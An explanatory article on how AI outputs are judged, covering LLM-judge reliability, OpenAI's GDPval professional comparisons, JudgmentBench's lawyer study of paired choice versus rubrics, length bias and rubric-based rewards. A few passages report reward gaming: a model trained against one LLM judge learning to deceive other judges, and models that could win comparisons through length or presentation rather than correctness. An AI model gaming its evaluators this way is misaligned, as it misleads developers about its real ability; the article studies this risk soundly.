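Direct marking worked better than paired choice for the one judge that could correctly answer many of the questions. Paired choice worked better for three of the four weak judges, though for gpt-oss-120b the difference amounts to about one pair of models. The ranking from Phi-4's paired choices was not much better than a random one.

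Phi-4's direct marking was far worse than random because it marked 77% of non-answers, such as "I don't know", as incorrect. This lowered the ranking of models that often declined to answer, including Claude models, which did so on 36% to 62% of the questions. The accuracy ranking counted only attempted answers, so it didn't penalise them. For the paired choices, Remeli and Hardt had removed every pair with a non-answer, so Phi-4 couldn't make the same mistake. Some of the advantage of paired choice for Phi-4 may therefore come from removing these pairs.

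Direct marking can also succeed by luck. Gemma was a very poor grader, accepting 91% of attempted answers as correct, but the few it rejected came mostly from the weakest models, which was enough to produce a decent ranking.

Comparing answers has a more general advantage over scoring them, because it rarely ends in a tie. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100 and also compare them directly. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 60% of the pairs in this test tied. In direct comparison, it called only 4% of them ties. Picking the better answer by score achieved 21% of the improvement over a random pick that a perfect judge would achieve, while direct comparison achieved 61%. About 500 very easy pairs inflate both figures, and the picks were checked against stored quality scores instead of an answer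 key. Still, the result suggests that a judge can often distinguish between answers that its scores are too coarse to separate.

### When the judge can't answer the question itself

A ranking can be correct even when many of the individual choices behind it are wrong. In the worked example, a judge that was wrong on 35% of deciding pairs still ranked the models correctly, as long as style was equal. But a reward model trained on the same judge's choices would have all of those mistakes in its training data.

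In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues examined individual judgements in business and finance. Nine analysts at a financial services company wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and each question took about an hour to write and check. Here is one of them, slightly shortened. On 1 April 2023, Abigail leases telephones for two years, paying $3,000 at once, $9,000 after a year and $9,000 at the end. How does the lease affect her accounts for 2023 under IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases?

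The standard lets companies spread the lease payments for cheap items such as telephones evenly over the lease. The total of $21,000 comes to $10,500 a year, and the lease covers nine months of 2023, so the expense for that year is $7,875. Abigail has paid only $3,000, so she also records the remaining $4,875 as owed. A judge who doesn't know the rule could easily prefer a fluent answer that records the $3,000 payment as the year's expense.

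Six language models answered these questions and 40 others in maths and reasoning, giving 1,200 answers. Each answer received three verdicts, each "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure". The analysts marked the finance answers with the reference answer in front of them, and marked an answer incorrect if any step was wrong. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 14% of answers without a clear verdict and made 604 deciding pairs from the rest. They then asked five of the models to pick the more correct answer in each pair.

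They then split the pairs by whether the judge had itself answered the question correctly. The table gives each judge's agreement with the human verdicts as Cohen's kappa. A reference is an answer given to the judge alongside the pair as a guide.

| Judge | Had answered correctly, no reference | Had answered wrongly, no reference | Had answered wrongly, own answer as reference | Had answered wrongly, human reference |
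|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Every judge did much worse on questions it had answered wrongly itself. GPT-4o's kappa of 0.78 corresponds to picking the correct answer in roughly 89% of pairs, and its kappa of 0.30 corresponds to roughly 65%. These pairs were probably easier than most, because the two answers came from different models and often differed a lot in quality.

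The two studies conflict less than they first seem to. A judge that is right 65% of the time on questions it can't answer matches the one in the worked example, whose choices add up to a correct ranking if style doesn't interfere. Phi-4 did no better than chance on the finance questions it had answered wrongly, and its paired choices on SimpleQA, where it could answer almost none of the questions, gave a ranking close to random. A weak judge can still rank models, but only if it has some ability to tell which answers are plausible, and that is hard to check without an answer key.

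Giving the judge a correct reference solved most of the problem. With a human-written reference, GPT-4o agreed with the analysts more on questions it had answered wrongly (0.83) than it did without a reference on questions it had answered correctly (0.78). The analysts had marked answers against the same references, so part of this agreement comes from the judge and the analysts following the same key, which matters less if the key is correct.

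References written by GPT-4o worked almost as well as human ones, provided a person had checked that they were correct. Unchecked references are risky because a judge that relies on a wrong one will reject correct answers. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed GPT-4's references for the 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, and found that 15 had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning. In one, a sign error gave a triangle an area of 0 instead of 3.

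Models also had a higher false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that a judge marks as correct, when judging their own answers than when judging other models' answers. This was true with every kind of reference, but the gap was especially large when the judge had no reference or used its own answer as one. The reason may be that a model that makes a mistake when answering tends to make it again when checking.

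A few months earlier, *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) had started from the same idea, that a model which answers a question correctly only some of the time will struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. It used 350 pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect. GPT-4o wrote both answers in each pair, which also kept their style similar. Many strong models of the time, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing at picking the correct answer.

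Models have improved a great deal since then, and can presumably judge many of the questions that GPT-4o couldn't. But Krumdick and colleagues' finding concerns questions that the judge can't answer, and even better models will have some of those. Developers most need a judge for questions at the limit of what their models can do.

Correctness is also among the qualities model judges disagree about most. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 model judges to compare pairs of answers overall and on 87 separate qualities, such as clarity and level of detail. When two judges preferred different answers, they still agreed 86% of the time on which answer had more of a given quality. The figure was 64% for factual accuracy and 66% for the correctness of the final answer.

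### What a ranking can't show

Bradley-Terry scores are relative, so one model comes first even if every model fails at the task. Remeli and Hardt point out that their method can't detect this "collective incompetence". A hospital choosing a model for drug doses needs to know how often the model is wrong, which it can't learn from a ranking of twelve models.

The comparison was possible because all five benchmarks have questions with clear answers. Remeli and Hardt conclude in their slides that paired choices can reflect how well models do a task in this "verifiable setting". They leave the question open for legal advice, essays and business plans. Developers often use paired choices for this kind of work, where a judge may be unable to tell which answer is right, even in principle, because several answers are defensible.

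Nobody had trained the models in this study to win the comparisons. Their habits of style, including the repetition, were side effects of other training and happened to do the ranking little harm. If a developer trained a model to produce answers the judge prefers, it could win many of the 58% of pairs that correctness doesn't decide. In the worked example, winning 55% of such pairs was enough to put the less accurate model first. A model judge may not detect the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model against one model judge, and it learned to deceive other model judges so well that it outranked several much stronger models in a test of creative writing.

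## GDPval: professionals comparing AI work with human work

Remeli and Hardt could check their rankings because every question had a known answer. Most paid work doesn't have one. Two accountants will write up the same audit differently, and both reports may be good. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) therefore had professionals from 44 occupations compare a model's work with that of an experienced person in the same occupation, without telling them which was which.

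### Making and checking the tasks

GDPval is named after gross domestic product. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of the US economy. In each sector, they picked the occupations with the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. The list includes lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers, private detectives and concierges.

The professionals who wrote the tasks had at least four years' experience and averaged 14. Fewer than one applicant in ten was selected. Each writer based a request on their own work, attached any files it needed and supplied a finished piece of work. OpenAI's models screened the tasks for obvious faults, such as a request that would take only five minutes. A general reviewer then checked each task against the project's rules, and someone from the same occupation checked that a colleague could do it with the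 files provided. A third reviewer worked with the writer on any remaining problems. Tasks went through five human reviews on average.

The full GDPval set has 1,320 tasks. The published comparisons cover 220 of them, five per occupation. These tasks took a professional nearly seven hours each on average. Because OpenAI selected the writers strictly and reviewers could send tasks back, the human work is probably better than most everyday office work.

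In another respect, the test is easier than a job. Graders rated 89% of the requests as well specified, while real clients often leave out important details. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out information such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

### One task, from request to score

The ICLR 2026 poster for *GDPval* shows one request in full. It is for a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii, where concierges book stays on the property for new and prospective members who are buying or building a home there. The task is to make a PDF with screenshots and the club's branding that shows the team every step of entering a reservation. Two Word files come with the request, one listing the steps and the other containing the screenshots.

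A grader from the same occupation gets the request, the two Word files and two unlabelled PDFs, one by the professional and one by a model. The grader ranks the PDFs and explains the ranking in writing. The grader can check much of the work by comparing the steps with the first Word file and seeing whether each screenshot is next to the right step. But the grader can see at a glance which PDF looks more like an official club document. If the more attractive PDF leaves out a step, a careful grader will notice and may choose the plainer one, but a hurried grader may miss the omission.

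GDPval's graders spent over an hour on a comparison on average, and 109 minutes on their first comparison for a task, while Xu and colleagues' experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question. In GDPval's main results, each model did every task three times and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

A win for the model counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Suppose one grader calls the model's PDF a win, another a tie and a third a loss. Its win rate is 33%, its average score is 50%, and its rate of wins or ties is 67%. OpenAI's headline figures use the rate of wins or ties, which was 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 paper.

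On this measure, 50% is a low bar for calling a model as good as a professional. If two equally good professionals tied on a fifth of their tasks and each won half of the rest, each would win or tie on 60% of them.

The researchers removed model names from the file names but left the style and content alone, so graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader who recognised a model's work might have marked it down or been impressed by it, so it's hard to know which way this biased the results.

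### What 71% agreement means

Patwardhan and colleagues measured the agreement between two graders of the same attempt as

agreement = 1 − |first score − second score|

Two wins give 1, a win and a tie give 0.5, and a win and a loss give 0. For the three graders above, the three pairs give 0.5, 0.5 and 0, an average of 33%. Over the whole test, agreement between human graders averaged 70.8%. That is slightly below the rates for the contractors who judged Reddit summaries (72%) and WebGPT's answers (73%), although GDPval's graders had far more experience and took much longer.

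OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, which agreed with the human graders 65.7% of the time. It agreed with them less when grading answers from capable OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that models favor their own answers. The researchers excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the automated grader couldn't grade them reliably, for instance when a task required internet access. They still recommend human graders.

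The automated grader seems to come close to the human agreement rate, but graders can agree often without looking at the work when one side usually wins. GPT-4o had a win rate of only 12.5%, so, leaving ties aside, a program that always chose the professional's work would agree with the human graders on 87.5% of GPT-4o's comparisons. For GPT-5, with a win rate of 39.0%, the same program would agree on 61%. Both measured agreement rates were highest for the weakest models, so an average over strong and weak models partly reflects how lopsided the comparisons were.

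Neither rate measures how often the graders were right. Agreement of 71% could mean that one piece of work in each pair is better and each grader independently identifies it about 82% of the time. But graders who ignored correctness could also agree 71% of the time, if they both chose the better-looking document in the 42% of pairs where one looks much better and each chose at random in the rest.

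The second case is surely too bleak, because the graders' written reasons often concern substance. The agreement rate alone can't show this, since it is the same in both cases. Disagreement also doesn't prove that someone made a mistake, just as it didn't for Xu and colleagues' two physicists.

### Why models won and lost

Patwardhan and colleagues grouped the written reasons for four models, giving each piece of work at most one label.

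| Model | Most common reason for losing | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Didn't fully follow instructions | Strongest on layout and appearance |
| GPT-5 | Formatting | Fewest failures to follow instructions, few accuracy errors |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Didn't fully follow instructions | Often left out promised files or ignored the data provided |
| Grok 4 | Didn't fully follow instructions | Same failures as Gemini, but few accuracy errors |

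All four models sometimes made up data or miscalculated. Claude Opus 4.1 came first overall, although GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the fewest accuracy errors. This is weaker evidence than it seems that appearance outweighed correctness. A report with a wrong total and an ugly table gets only one label, so the accuracy counts may miss errors. Following instructions is also partly a matter of correctness, since a missing spreadsheet is a worse failure than a wrong figure in one. Claude did best on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, while GPT-5 did best on plain text, where layout matters less.

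An experiment with GPT-5 gives more direct evidence that appearance affects the win rate. More than half of the PDFs the model produced contained stray black squares. The researchers gave it long instructions, mostly about using fonts, making charts legible, and converting each page to an image and inspecting it. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points.

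Some of that gain may have come from better content, because the instructions also told GPT-5 to check its work against the request. The graders were right to care about black squares, because a client would not accept them. But a developer who saw only the five-point rise could easily conclude that the model had become better at accounting or nursing.

### How a win rate can hide a grave error

The researchers asked other professionals how bad GPT-5's work was on tasks it had lost. The two middle figures below are calculated from the published totals.

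| Rating of GPT-5's losing work | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic: harmful or dangerously wrong | about 3% |
| Bad: not fit for use | about 26% |
| Acceptable, but the professional's was better | about 48% |
| Better than the professional's after all | about 23% |

The "catastrophic" label covered work that would insult a customer, give a wrong diagnosis, recommend fraud or lead to physical harm. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so catastrophic losses made up no more than about 2% of all its work in the test, or one case in 55. A nurse who gave dangerous advice at that rate would soon lose the job.

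A win rate counts every loss the same. Suppose model X loses 50 tasks out of 100, each time because its work needs $100 of polishing. Model Y loses 45 tasks: 44 for the same reason and one because of an error that costs the client $20,000. Y has the higher win rate, but its losses cost $24,400 in total, compared with $5,000 for X.

Errors that the grader misses are worse, because work containing them can still win and count in the model's favor. The researchers had severity rated only for work that lost, so the 3% leaves out any grave errors in work that won or tied.

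*DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work by Surge AI, a company that sells training data, describes a mistake that is easy to miss. A client named Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax exclusion of up to $250,000. It didn't mention that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027, because the seller must have lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale. If the sale fell through and took another year, the omission could be very expensive. A grader might well prefer this answer to a less readable one that gave the deadline, unless they thought of the deadline themselves.

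Grave errors also matter for OpenAI's estimate of how much money models save. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a professional who has GPT-5 try a task, reviews the result and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. Doing the task without AI costs $361 on average, and a review costs $86. With a win rate of 39%, the expected cost is

86 + 0.61 × 361 = $306

plus less than a dollar for the model, which saves about $54 per task. The researchers point out that this leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Suppose the professional uses all of the winning work, and one piece in a hundred hides a serious error. That comes to one error per 256 tasks, on which the professional saves about $14,000. A single error that costs more than that wipes out the savings.

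Errors this rare are hard to measure with a test of this size. Each model produced 660 pieces of work for the main results. If each piece had a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a grave error, even a perfect grader would have a 52% chance of finding none.

### Is there a better way to judge such work?

The best argument for GDPval's method is that nobody can write an answer key for a sales presentation or a care plan, because the key would have to anticipate every good way of doing the task. An experienced professional can recognise a good approach they hadn't thought of, and can tell when a technically complete report would be useless to its reader. Clients also choose work by its overall quality, which includes clear layout. The result shows how the model's work compares with a person's, which a score of 7 out of 10 would not. The test also has no ceiling, because the researchers can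 replace the human work with a stronger baseline as models improve.

A little evidence suggests that GDPval results match what customers want. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that departments where a new model improved more on GDPval also tended to increase their use of such models faster. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) gives the correlation as 0.34 across 19 departments, which is few enough that the result could be chance. Even a strong correlation would show only that use grew faster where GDPval scores improved more, and that might also happen if the work merely looked better.

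The main objection, which Xu and colleagues raised about long answers, is that a single choice mixes accuracy with other qualities. The professional's own work may also contain mistakes, so the model's work can beat it and still be wrong. A review of 109 minutes is thorough, but it is only about a quarter of the time the task takes, so graders who have to read two pieces of work can't redo every calculation.

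GDPval tasks can also have a partial answer key. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a later version by an independent testing company, includes a GDPval task in which a technician draws a stage plan for a touring band. There are many good ways to draw it, but the drummer needs a monitor speaker at about the ten o'clock position, the accordion needs its own connection box, and the speakers must be numbered counterclockwise from stage right. A grader could check these requirements with a rubric and use paired choice for the look of the plan. The rubric would catch a missing speaker even on a beautiful drawing, but not a problem that nobody had thought to list.

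### The results of 2026

Models have improved quickly on this test. The ICLR poster for *GDPval* reports that the top model won or tied against industry professionals about 74% of the time. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The poster's figure comes from human preferences, and the April figures presumably do too. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes results from the public GDPval leaderboard, says a human expert scores the work by blind comparison. Epoch AI shows wins alone by default, with an option to include ties. Whether ties count matters at these levels. For example, if 30% of GPT-5.5's comparisons were ties, it would have beaten the professional outright only 55% of the time.

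The rise in win rate from 47.6% to 84.9% is too large for better presentation alone to explain, since earlier models often lost because they left out files or ignored instructions. But as those failures become rare, more of the choices probably depend on presentation, so the same increase in win rate may be weaker evidence of improved correctness at 85% than it was at 45%.

The most recent rankings use AI models as judges. Artificial Analysis runs the same 220 tasks but compares models with each other instead of with professionals. Its first version used Gemini 3 Pro as the only judge, and GPT-5.2 led, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says the current version draws one judge for each comparison from a panel of three: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The judge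 sees the task, the reference files and the two submissions in random order. A Bradley-Terry model that accounts for each judge's quality converts the verdicts into Elo ratings.

In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of 25 to 27 points, so the three are effectively tied. On the usual Elo scale, a nine-point lead means winning about 51% of the time. The ratings can't be converted into OpenAI's percentages because the comparisons don't include professionals' work. They also depend on how reliable the model judges are, though using three judges from different companies should at least reduce any favoritism towards one company's models.

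Artificial Analysis has since dropped this test from its main index of model ability. The index now includes AA-Briefcase, a test of business projects that last several weeks. Artificial Analysis scores the work using pass-or-fail checks on whether the model used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions, plus two separate paired comparisons, one of the quality of the analysis and one of the presentation. An attractive layout can still raise the total score, but it can't turn a failed check into a pass.

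Artificial Analysis's test of legal work, built with the legal AI company Harvey, is stricter about grave errors. In Harvey's own studies, when two answers were otherwise thorough, experts named made-up content as a main reason for preferring one over the other. Artificial Analysis gives a task no credit if the work contains even one serious fabrication, however good the rest is. A model searches for statements that contradict the case documents or have no basis in them, and a second stage re-examines each one before it counts. The check doesn't cover whether citations of statutes and case law are correct.

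## JudgmentBench: lawyers comparing and scoring legal work

GDPval's professionals only compared pieces of work, so the results don't show whether scoring with a rubric would have worked better. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers used both methods. In the November 2026 version, 51 lawyers judged model-written work on 30 tasks of the kind that large US law firms bill for. On some tasks they chose the better of two pieces, and on others they scored one piece at a time with a rubric.

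The lawyers had 3 to 35 years' experience, with a median of 10. Eleven worked at two large firms and took part pro bono. The data company Snorkel AI, a partner in the study, recruited and paid the other 40. The tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a test by the legal AI company Harvey, whose experts also wrote the rubrics. One task is to write questions for prospective jurors, and another is to redraft a clause in the client's favor. Each rubric has 2 to 26 criteria.

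### Building three levels of quality

To test which method is better at identifying good work, the researchers needed to know which work was good, but lawyers have no agreed way to measure that. In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026), Russell Yang discussed one possible measure, how often a judge's ruling cites each side's brief. But a side with strong facts may get more citations for a weaker brief. Another option was to collect work from lawyers with different amounts of experience. That would take a great deal of expert time, and checking that the senior lawyers' work was better would still require the measure of quality the researchers lacked.

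Yang and colleagues therefore built the differences in. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 each task, the most relevant passages from its documents, and a profile of six qualities:

- analytical depth
- precision, meaning close attention to exact wording
- completeness
- clarity of reasoning
- judgement, meaning willingness to take a position
- nuance

The researchers set all six to the same level, "excellent", "good" or "intermediate", and generated 50 versions of each task at each level. A law firm partner found the differences plausible. GPT-5.4 chose the excellent version over the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good one over the intermediate one in 67 of 100.

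These levels don't measure correctness, because none of the six qualities is legal accuracy. A model told to write an excellent memo may misread the contract and take a firm position based on that misreading, since firmness is part of the profile, while a model told to write an intermediate one may cite the right statute. The level records only what the researchers asked the model for. If a lawyer rejects a memo written at the excellent level because it contains an error, the study counts that choice as wrong.

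### Choices against scores

For each task, a lawyer received one version from each level. Under paired choice, they compared all three possible pairs, with no ties allowed and instructions to follow even a slight preference. Under the rubric, they scored each version separately. The two methods alternated from task to task, and no lawyer used both on the same task.

| | Paired choice | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
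| Judgements collected | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Single judgements that match the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Tasks with excellent above intermediate, after pooling | 29 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Tasks with excellent above good, after pooling | 25 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Tasks with good above intermediate, after pooling | 28 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
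| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rubric's result in the second row comes from comparing the scores a lawyer gave to two versions, with equal scores counted as half right. Paired choice did better by 12.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 18.6) and took less than half the time.

All eight model judges tested also matched the intended order more often when choosing than when scoring. Claude Opus 4.8 matched it in 46.5% of its rubric comparisons and 89.0% of its choices, compared with 66.9% of the lawyers' choices. This doesn't show that it judges legal work better than the lawyers, because an earlier model from the same family wrote all the memos. Opus 4.8 may simply be good at recognising what that model does when told to be excellent.

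*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) also finds that model judges disagree much less about systems when they choose between two answers than when they score answers from 0 to 5. However, when they choose, the order in which they see the answers affects the result.

### How 67% per choice becomes 0.908

The lawyers' individual choices matched the intended order only two times out of three, but the ranking pooled from those choices was nearly perfect.

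On average, 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer independently picks the higher level 66.9% of the time, a majority of the 17 picks it about 93% of the time. The researchers pooled the choices with a Bradley-Terry model rather than a majority vote, but the result was similar. The model put 82 of the 90 pairs of levels, or 91%, in the intended order.

The rank correlation for one task is 1 if all three levels are in order and 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped. Perfect order on 25 tasks and one such swap on each of the other five would give an average of 0.917, close to the actual 0.908.

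With enough independent judges, their combined choices would approach a correlation of 1 even if each judge were very weak. If each judge were right 51% of the time, a panel would need nearly 7,000 of them for the majority to be right 95% of the time. So 0.908 fairly describes what 17 lawyers can do together, but it is little help in deciding how far to trust one lawyer's choice, which is often the only judgment available for a pair when training a reward model.

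Pooling doesn't help rubric scores in the same way. Averaging many lawyers' scores reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but the lawyers all use the same criteria. If those criteria don't reward what separates excellent work from good work, adding more scores makes the estimate more precise without correcting the ranking.

The lawyers' choices agreed with the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time. That is lower than the rates for Reddit summaries and WebGPT, but lawyers comparing the same levels mostly saw different versions. Any two lawyers favored the same level 55.3% of the time, close to the 55.7% expected if each independently matched the intended order 66.9% of the time. Their departures from the intended order therefore look nearly independent, which is why pooling their choices worked so well. But this check can't detect a shared preference for a feature that nearly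 always accompanies the higher level, as greater length did.

### Rewriting the weaker work to be longer

A program that always picked the longer version would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time, better than any lawyer or model. On a typical task, the excellent version was twice as long as the intermediate one.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect of length by asking 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. Each pair kept its excellent version, but Claude wrote a new lower-level version that was longer than the excellent one by about as much as the old one had been shorter. For example, if the excellent memo had 2,000 words and the intermediate one 1,000, the new intermediate memo would have about 3,000. Claude's instructions were otherwise the same, including the quality level.

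| Pair | Comparisons | Excellent version won before | Excellent version won after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

Once the lower-level work was longer, the lawyers preferred it more often than not. To estimate how much of the original advantage went with length, the researchers assumed that being longer had helped the excellent version exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it. With Q for the effect of everything else and L for the effect of length, the win rates are

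before: 50% + Q + L = 70.3%

after: 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

L is half the difference between the two rates, or about 13.3 percentage points, which leaves 7.0 points for Q. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance, and the excellent version would win about 57% of the time if both versions were equally long. With only 12 lawyers, the estimate is imprecise, and length's share could plausibly be from 44% to 94%.

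The assumption of symmetry is also doubtful. In the example, the excellent memo goes from twice its rival's length to two thirds of it, and these changes may not have equal and opposite effects.

The lawyers may have been biased towards length, since the winner changed even though the quality setting stayed the same. They also worked too fast to read closely. The published ratios and word counts suggest that the three versions of a typical task had very roughly 1,000, 1,400 and 2,000 words, or 4,400 in total, and three choices at the median pace take less than six minutes. A lawyer who skims two memos can easily see which one covers more ground, but will have more trouble spotting a misstated deadline.

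The other reading is that the longer work was more thorough. Clients pay lawyers to think of exceptions and unlikely events, and covering them takes space. When Claude had to write 3,000 words instead of 1,000, it presumably added analysis as well as padding, so the new memo may have been better than the excellent one, even though its instructions called for intermediate work. Speed doesn't clearly support the bias reading either. The lawyers' choices matched the intended order 70.8% of the time in the slower half of the evaluations and 64.9% in the faster half. If hurried lawyers had just been picking the longer memo, they would have matched the order more often than lawyers who took longer.

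Rubric scores from GPT-5.4 give some evidence on what the extra words contained.

| Level | Average points earned | Average points deducted | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

Memos twice as long earned about 10% more points for content that Harvey's experts had listed, but GPT-5.4 also deducted over 50% more for faults. This isn't surprising, since a longer memo has more room for mistakes. Still, it suggests that the excellent work was no freer of errors than the rest. These deductions come from only one model, though, and human scorers' deductions made little difference to the rankings.

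We can't tell from the study which reading is right, because nobody checked the memos for legal accuracy. Either way, a developer who trains on these choices faces the same risk. The longer work won two thirds of the time, so a reward model could learn to favor length, as the one for Reddit summaries did. The language model could then raise its score by writing more, whether or not the additions were useful or true.

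### The most senior lawyers

| Years of experience | Choices that match the intended order | Rubric comparisons that match it | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 74.6% | 64.9% | 9.7 |
| 4–7 | 74.3% | 55.5% | 18.7 |
| 8–11 | 67.5% | 55.5% | 12.0 |
| 12–15 | 68.6% | 51.4% | 17.2 |
| 16–19 | 63.7% | 55.0% | 8.6 |
| 20 or more | 55.7% | 50.6% | 5.0 |

Paired choice had its smallest advantage among lawyers with at least 20 years' experience, whose choices matched the intended order only slightly more often than chance. In his June talk, Yang suggested that a similar pattern in the rank correlations came from senior lawyers judging fewer tasks. That can't fully explain the win rates in this table, which don't depend on the number of judgements in the same way. But the most senior group had only seven lawyers, so the drop may reflect a few people's tastes.

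Senior lawyers probably disagree with the prompt about what makes work excellent. If the levels measured correctness, this result would mean that lawyers get worse at recognising correct work as they gain experience, which is hard to believe. A partner who reads memos all day may want the answer in one page. Senior lawyers may also notice errors that junior lawyers miss, and reject the memo meant to be excellent for that reason. The data don't show which explanation is right, but either is a reason to be careful about treating the most common preference in a group as the expert one.

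### Why the rubric scores were so close to chance

Yang and colleagues compared the points that human scorers gave on each criterion to work of different quality levels, and about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. Excellent work got more points than intermediate work in 14.1% of the comparisons between the two, and fewer in 10.5%.

Some of these ties may be correct. One task is to identify the form a company must file for a contested vote, and its rubric has two criteria. If all three memos name the right form, they deserve the same points for it, even if one includes more about strategy. Such a rubric can test correctness well and still fail to separate levels that differ mainly in depth.

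But the scoring was also noisy. When several lawyers scored the same memo, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.442 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The rubrics may also have been a poor fit for these memos. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of methods for grading legal answers, points out that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded work. He also objects that the three levels differ on all six qualities at once, whereas real answers differ in which issues they discuss, and rubrics are designed to capture that difference.

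Yang and colleagues partly tested this second objection. They generated memos with mixed profiles, such as excellent precision with intermediate completeness, and had GPT-5.4, but no lawyers, judge 1,500 pairs. The model matched the intended order in 58% of choices and 45% of rubric comparisons. This gap between the two methods was similar to the one for neighbouring levels in the original design.

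The advantage of comparison may disappear on real exam papers. Nagl describes a study of 205 student answers from four US law school exams. GPT-5's grades closely tracked the professor's when the model had the professor's rubric, and comparing the answers in pairs with the same rubric didn't improve the results.

### What a rubric records that a choice doesn't

Suppose two associates write memos on a merger and a partner prefers the second. From that choice alone, the first associate learns only that their memo lost. With a rubric, the partner might give both memos credit for identifying the change-of-control clause, but only the second credit for noting the deadline for giving notice under it. The first associate can then add the deadline or, if the memo already mentions it, show the partner the paragraph and ask for the point.

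In German law exams, candidates have a right to the essential reasons for their grade, and examiners must apply the same standard to every answer. Nagl argues that a bare preference meets neither requirement. It also doesn't give a grade that is independent of who else took the exam. He recommends paired choice for ranking models and rubrics for grading exams.

Readers can also audit rubrics. They can see if a criterion is wrong, or if it rewards one conclusion when another is just as defensible, and the grader can correct it for everyone.

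A grader who can see the standard can still miss a grave error. In a Polish study that Nagl describes, a model grading a professional exam was given the official criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave three model-written judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100, but the examination committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

### Rubrics as training rewards

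Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn a model judge's verdicts on a rubric's criteria into a training reward with a simple formula:

reward = weight of the criteria met / total weight

They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. If a rubric has one of each, an answer that misses only the important criterion scores 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65. In their experiments, showing the judge the whole rubric and letting it give one score from 1 to 10 worked even better.

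Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in this way and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. The model scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% after training on plain scores from 1 to 10 and 31.7% when the judge had a reference answer but no rubric. HealthBench uses rubrics, which may favor this kind of training. But on GPQA Diamond, which is graded against an answer key, a model trained with science rubrics also did better than one trained on plain scores. They didn't compare rubrics with paired choices.

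*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) comes closer to that comparison. A language model wrote a checklist for each request and scored two answers against it. The higher-scoring answer became the "chosen" one of the pair for direct preference optimisation. In other runs, one of two existing reward models picked the chosen answer.

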